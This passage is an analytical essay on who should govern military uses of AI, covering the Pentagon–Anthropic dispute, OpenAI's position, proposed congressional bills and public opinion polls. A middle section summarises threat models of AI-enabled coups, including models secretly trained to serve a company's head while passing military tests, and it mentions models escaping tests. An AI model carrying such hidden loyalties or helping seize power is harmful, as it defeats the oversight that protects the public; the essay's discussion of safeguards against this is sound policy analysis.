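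Luckey is also right that a supplier's limits involve political judgments. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI and other global problems, describes one of Luckey's examples. Even if a contract only forbids the military to target innocent civilians, someone has to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. Fried adds that if every lab wrote its own limits, an operation could comply with one supplier's policy and violate another's.

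These limits give a company less power when the government can buy elsewhere. Luckey cites Google, which withdrew in 2018 from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. The Pentagon continued the program with other contractors. *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, 2026) says the Pentagon also had alternatives to Claude in 2026. It describes the leading models as almost interchangeable and notes that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models.

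A lab's refusal would matter much more if that lab were far ahead of its rivals. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* warns that a small advantage could multiply once AI systems help build their successors. A company with such a lead could come close to having the veto that Luckey fears.

Even then, election alone would not entitle officials to require any lawful use. Winning an election gives a President authority over what the government does, but it does not oblige everyone else to help. A use is lawful if no law forbids it, so the Army may lawfully have recruitment posters printed, and a printer may lawfully turn down the job. To force the printer to accept, officials would need a law allowing it, passed by Congress, which voters also elect. President Truman, though elected, had to give up the steel mills he had seized because he had no such law.

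Officials also have a large say in what counts as lawful. The Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, and government lawyers are usually the first to interpret the surveillance statutes. Elections do little to check classified programs that voters don't know about.

Altman deferred to officials only in part. He said OpenAI would not switch off its models over a lawful military decision it disagreed with, but would do so if the government broke the rules. A few days later, he told employees that operational decisions belonged entirely to the military, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026). But he promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he thought it would violate the Constitution, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026).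 Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked 'Sloppy'* (2026) reports that he was seeking contract changes to keep intelligence agencies such as the NSA from relying on OpenAI's services.

Altman and Amodei therefore both thought a company could set some limits of its own. They disagreed more about which limits to set and how to enforce them. OpenAI relied heavily on technical safeguards, which it could change at its own discretion. According to Slashdot, the company said this approach gave it "far more influence over outcomes" than fixed contract terms would. Pentagon lawyers can read a contract clause before signing, but an officer may discover a technical limit only when the model refuses a request, so the objection to executives influencing military operations applies at least as much to OpenAI's safeguards as to Anthropic's two written exceptions.

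### The argument for companies

Amodei's first reason for limits was that Anthropic knew Claude's weaknesses, and he thought Claude was too unreliable to select and attack targets on its own. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives a more political reason. He wants democracies to use AI for their defense, except in ways that would make them more like the autocracies they oppose. He worries especially about governments surveilling their own people, and about drone armies that a handful of people could command without anyone else's cooperation.

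On this view, a company that refuses to help with such uses protects the public from its own government. Amodei's essay also describes AI companies as a possible danger, and he does not claim that labs should govern.

Companies' technical knowledge is a good reason to let them set some limits on how their products are used. Castro (2026) notes in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* that contractors in fields such as aerospace routinely set safety standards and operating limits for what they sell. But an engineer who knows how often a model misidentifies a target has no special authority on whether the government should buy Americans' location data. More generally, Pope Leo XIV rejects the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern" in an encyclical quoted by Fried.

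A company's right to refuse a sale is easier to defend. Castro works for a technology policy institute partly funded by companies, and Sanders and Schneier are sharp critics of the industry, but all three think the Pentagon may choose what to buy and a company may choose what to sell. Refusing keeps a company out of work it considers wrong, but does little to stop that work if a competitor will do it. OpenAI, for example, announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

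Commercial pressure makes companies an even less reliable check. Castro warned that if the Pentagon insisted on unrestricted models, some suppliers would leave the market and others would weaken their safeguards. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah conceded at the presentation of the Pope's encyclical that developers cannot set the ethical limits of their own systems alone, because competition and money influence what they build.

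Sanders and Schneier call Amodei's stance "primarily posturing", since a reputation for trustworthiness attracts customers. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store that weekend. But Anthropic expected the full restrictions to cost it billions of dollars, so its refusal was not an obvious way to make money. Whatever the motive, a future chief executive could drop the limits without asking the public.

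The Strategist argues that a democratic state has a legitimacy that companies lack, because it exists to serve all its people and answers to them. A company that can refuse to help with surveillance can just as easily refuse to help defend an ally, and voters who disagreed could not remove its executives. A refusal is easier to defend when the company is controlling its own conduct than when it is setting national policy.

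### Are Anthropic's defenders hypocritical or naive?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who helped fund the campaign for light AI regulation, accused supporters of regulation of hypocrisy, posting that everyone who had favored government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who had called for government oversight for years, replied that supporting public rules does not commit anyone to supporting arbitrary punishment. Someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes.

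A law that makes every lab test its models is very different from a penalty for one lab that rejected a contract, and that difference answers Andreessen's charge as he put it. A harder objection is that anyone who asks for an agency with the power to block models has to expect that officials they distrust will sometimes run it. Two days after Amodei called for a legal power to block models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to take two of Anthropic's models offline.

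Supporters of such powers can be consistent if they say in advance when officials may use them and accept the same rules under a President they oppose. By that test, people who condemn AI regulation as government overreach but welcomed the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic could also be hypocrites.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought Anthropic was unrealistic. Amodei had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson argued that no government would let a private company build something that powerful on its own terms. He thought Anthropic would have to submit to the government, which would otherwise try to destroy it.

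Wiblin objects that this may predict what powerful governments do but cannot justify it. He also doubts that fear of private power explains the Pentagon's conduct. Officials who feared it would have dealt with the whole industry and asked Congress for new laws, but the Pentagon punished one company and offered its rivals contracts. This second point has weakened a little since he made it in March 2026. Officials later sought early access to several labs' models and asked OpenAI to limit a release, though Trump still opposed strict regulation.

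Court rulings have not settled whether Anthropic was naive. Wiblin expected Anthropic to win an early injunction, and it did the day after he recorded his essay. But in September an appeals court upheld the second designation.

Wiblin also rejects the charge that Anthropic's conditions were undemocratic. He argues that democracy requires people to be free to refuse work they find immoral, whereas states such as China and North Korea demand total cooperation. This goes slightly too far, since democracies also compel people to pay taxes, serve on juries and sometimes fight. But they normally do so under general laws, and no law required Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defense secretary might welcome contractual limits because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

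### If one group directed advanced AI alone

Who decides matters more if AI can replace the people whose cooperation a government needs. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examine how a small group, or even one person, could use such AI to seize power in an established democracy.

A traditional coup needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough of them can stop it by refusing. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this check:

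- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A President or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. He would no longer have to persuade anyone to take part.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could train models to serve him while appearing to serve their users. The armed forces might test these models, find nothing wrong and install them in weapons.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a lab or the government could keep the most capable systems to themselves, and use them for hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design until nobody could resist them.

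This is a serious objection to giving either side sole control. If the Pentagon could remove every safeguard from a model, it might remove the one against helping with an illegal seizure of power. The term "any lawful use" would formally exclude a coup, but a model that obeyed every order would still help with one. If a company had sole control, it could give the model a loyalty that no customer could detect. The government's lawyers raised a milder version of this fear when they argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future Claude.

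The danger depends on AI becoming much better than people at many kinds of work, and on armed forces being willing to rely on it. Officers would have strong reasons to test such systems and keep people in command. But a government that feared losing a war might give AI more control than it would in peacetime, and some safeguards would take years to build.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers:

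- write rules against helping anyone seize power illegitimately, and apply them to the company's own leaders
- let auditors look for secret loyalties
- protect models well enough that nobody can steal or quietly alter them
- share information about their best systems, and access to them, with several independent groups

They also recommend that governments:

- set rules for their own use of advanced AI, including a requirement that military systems obey the law
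- prevent any one person from commanding enough of these systems to stage a coup
- supervise the leading AI projects more closely
- buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers

Anthropic's refusal only partly fits this approach. It limited the Pentagon, but outsiders could not be sure what limits Anthropic placed on itself.

### The argument for Congress

Sanders and Schneier conclude that the public should not rely on either the Pentagon or Anthropic. If Americans find mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, they argue, Congress should restrict what the military does. If people dislike how officials pressure suppliers, Congress should strengthen the legal protections around government purchasing.

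Castro similarly thinks a cabinet secretary and a chief executive should not settle the limits of military AI in a private negotiation. He thinks Congress should define which uses are lawful, the Pentagon should have the final say over those uses, and officials should publish detailed rules on human control and auditing. He warns that if officials can remove a safeguard by threatening a company's contract, companies will treat every safeguard as negotiable.

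A law could limit government surveillance in ways a contract cannot. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, admitted that the company "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", according to Kahn. OpenAI's contract could restrict only what its own models did with the data. If Congress required a warrant before agencies bought Americans' location records, the rule would cover every agency and every AI supplier. Had such a law existed, Anthropic would have had much less reason to insist on its own ban.

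But legislators are slow. Eleven AI bills passed House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff admitted in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress had failed to regulate social media and had left companies to regulate themselves. He also doubted that all his colleagues had been studying AI's dangers.

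Congress can also make bad decisions. It could authorize the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support, and the law would give officials more power. Castro and Schneier's position is therefore stronger if companies keep the right to refuse a sale even after Congress sets the rules.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI, plus a ban on superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three regulatory proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the ban in September. The libertarian magazine Reason covers it in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

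| Proposal | Main sponsors | What companies could no longer decide alone | What the President could no longer decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Rep. Lori Trahan | Whether outsiders check their models | Whether a federal system for evaluating models exists |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | When to release an advanced model | Whether approval before release is voluntary |
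| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Which safety standards to meet, and potentially how fast to increase capabilities | Whether companies have to meet federal standards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | Whether to build superintelligence | Whether to permit it |

The FRONTIER Act leaves companies the most freedom, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan introduced the original version in July as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that this version would have set duties based on a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. According to Policy Gradients, it would also have overridden new state laws on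 audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revision does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. But Trump's June order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, so the bill would require by law what officials had so far obtained through requests and export controls.

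The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three regulatory proposals. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally, which might catch a dangerous agent before it escaped from a test. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organizations for the checking. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders.

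CAISI could make companies set and stay within limits on how quickly their models' capabilities grow. It could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

The sponsors describe the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If this had been law in June 2026, Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5, but he would have had to argue that the jailbreak met that test. Anthropic could then have disputed the danger itself instead of whether export law covered a chatbot. However, unless the final bill also limits the use of export controls, a future Commerce Secretary could avoid the test by sending another is-informed letter.

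The timing of the SAFE AI Act is also a problem, because officials could block releases before most of the standards meant to guide them take effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, officials could halt a model that winter, but most of the new duties would not begin until July 2028.

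The Sanders-Casar bill would take the more basic decision of whether to develop advanced AI away from both companies and the President. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Reason objects that the ban would cover existing AI. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That is closer to what CAISI could do under the SAFE AI Act, except that Congress would make the decision itself.

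A coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute had asked the Senate in September for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of state laws. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition called binding standards a minimum, which the FRONTIER Act would not meet.

None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe restricts military surveillance or autonomous weapons. The three regulatory proposals would give the executive branch more power over companies but would not settle the dispute that led Castro and Schneier to call for legislation. They would also do little about a President who misused AI, although government evaluators or outside auditors might discover a company's secret loyalties.

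None of the four proposals is likely to pass soon. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then take control, which may help, but SAFE has only one Republican sponsor and the other two regulatory proposals have none. Trump could veto any of them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

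The executive branch is adding its own requirements. The Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. The September accord did not set that deadline, and the task force has no statutory power to punish a company that misses it.

### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a national poll of adults published on 30 September, 3 percent said they had a lot of trust in them, 21 percent some, 29 percent not so much and 45 percent none at all (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

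They were not much happier with the President. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 percent of US adults in an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Few thought either party was better at dealing with it. The disapproval was partly a judgment on Trump, so it does not mean that 67 percent would take AI policy away from whoever is President.

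People still wanted the government to act. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI developers "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. Quinnipiac also asked people to choose among four options for the pace of development. Slowing down was the most popular, with 47 percent, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

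A YouGov/Economist poll was more relevant to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to Wiblin, who cited it in March, almost twice as many people supported letting AI companies set limits on military use as supported giving the military a free hand. He does not give the percentages, sample size or exact question. A free hand also sounds broader than the Pentagon's request for any *lawful* use, which more people might have accepted.

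Wiblin asks whether it is democratic to deny people the restrictions they want. But public support in a poll does not give a company the authority to impose them, just as a low approval rating does not take away a President's powers. Strong support for "independent" standards also does not show who people think should write or enforce them. A respondent who wants such standards could support the outside organizations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts or the government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act.
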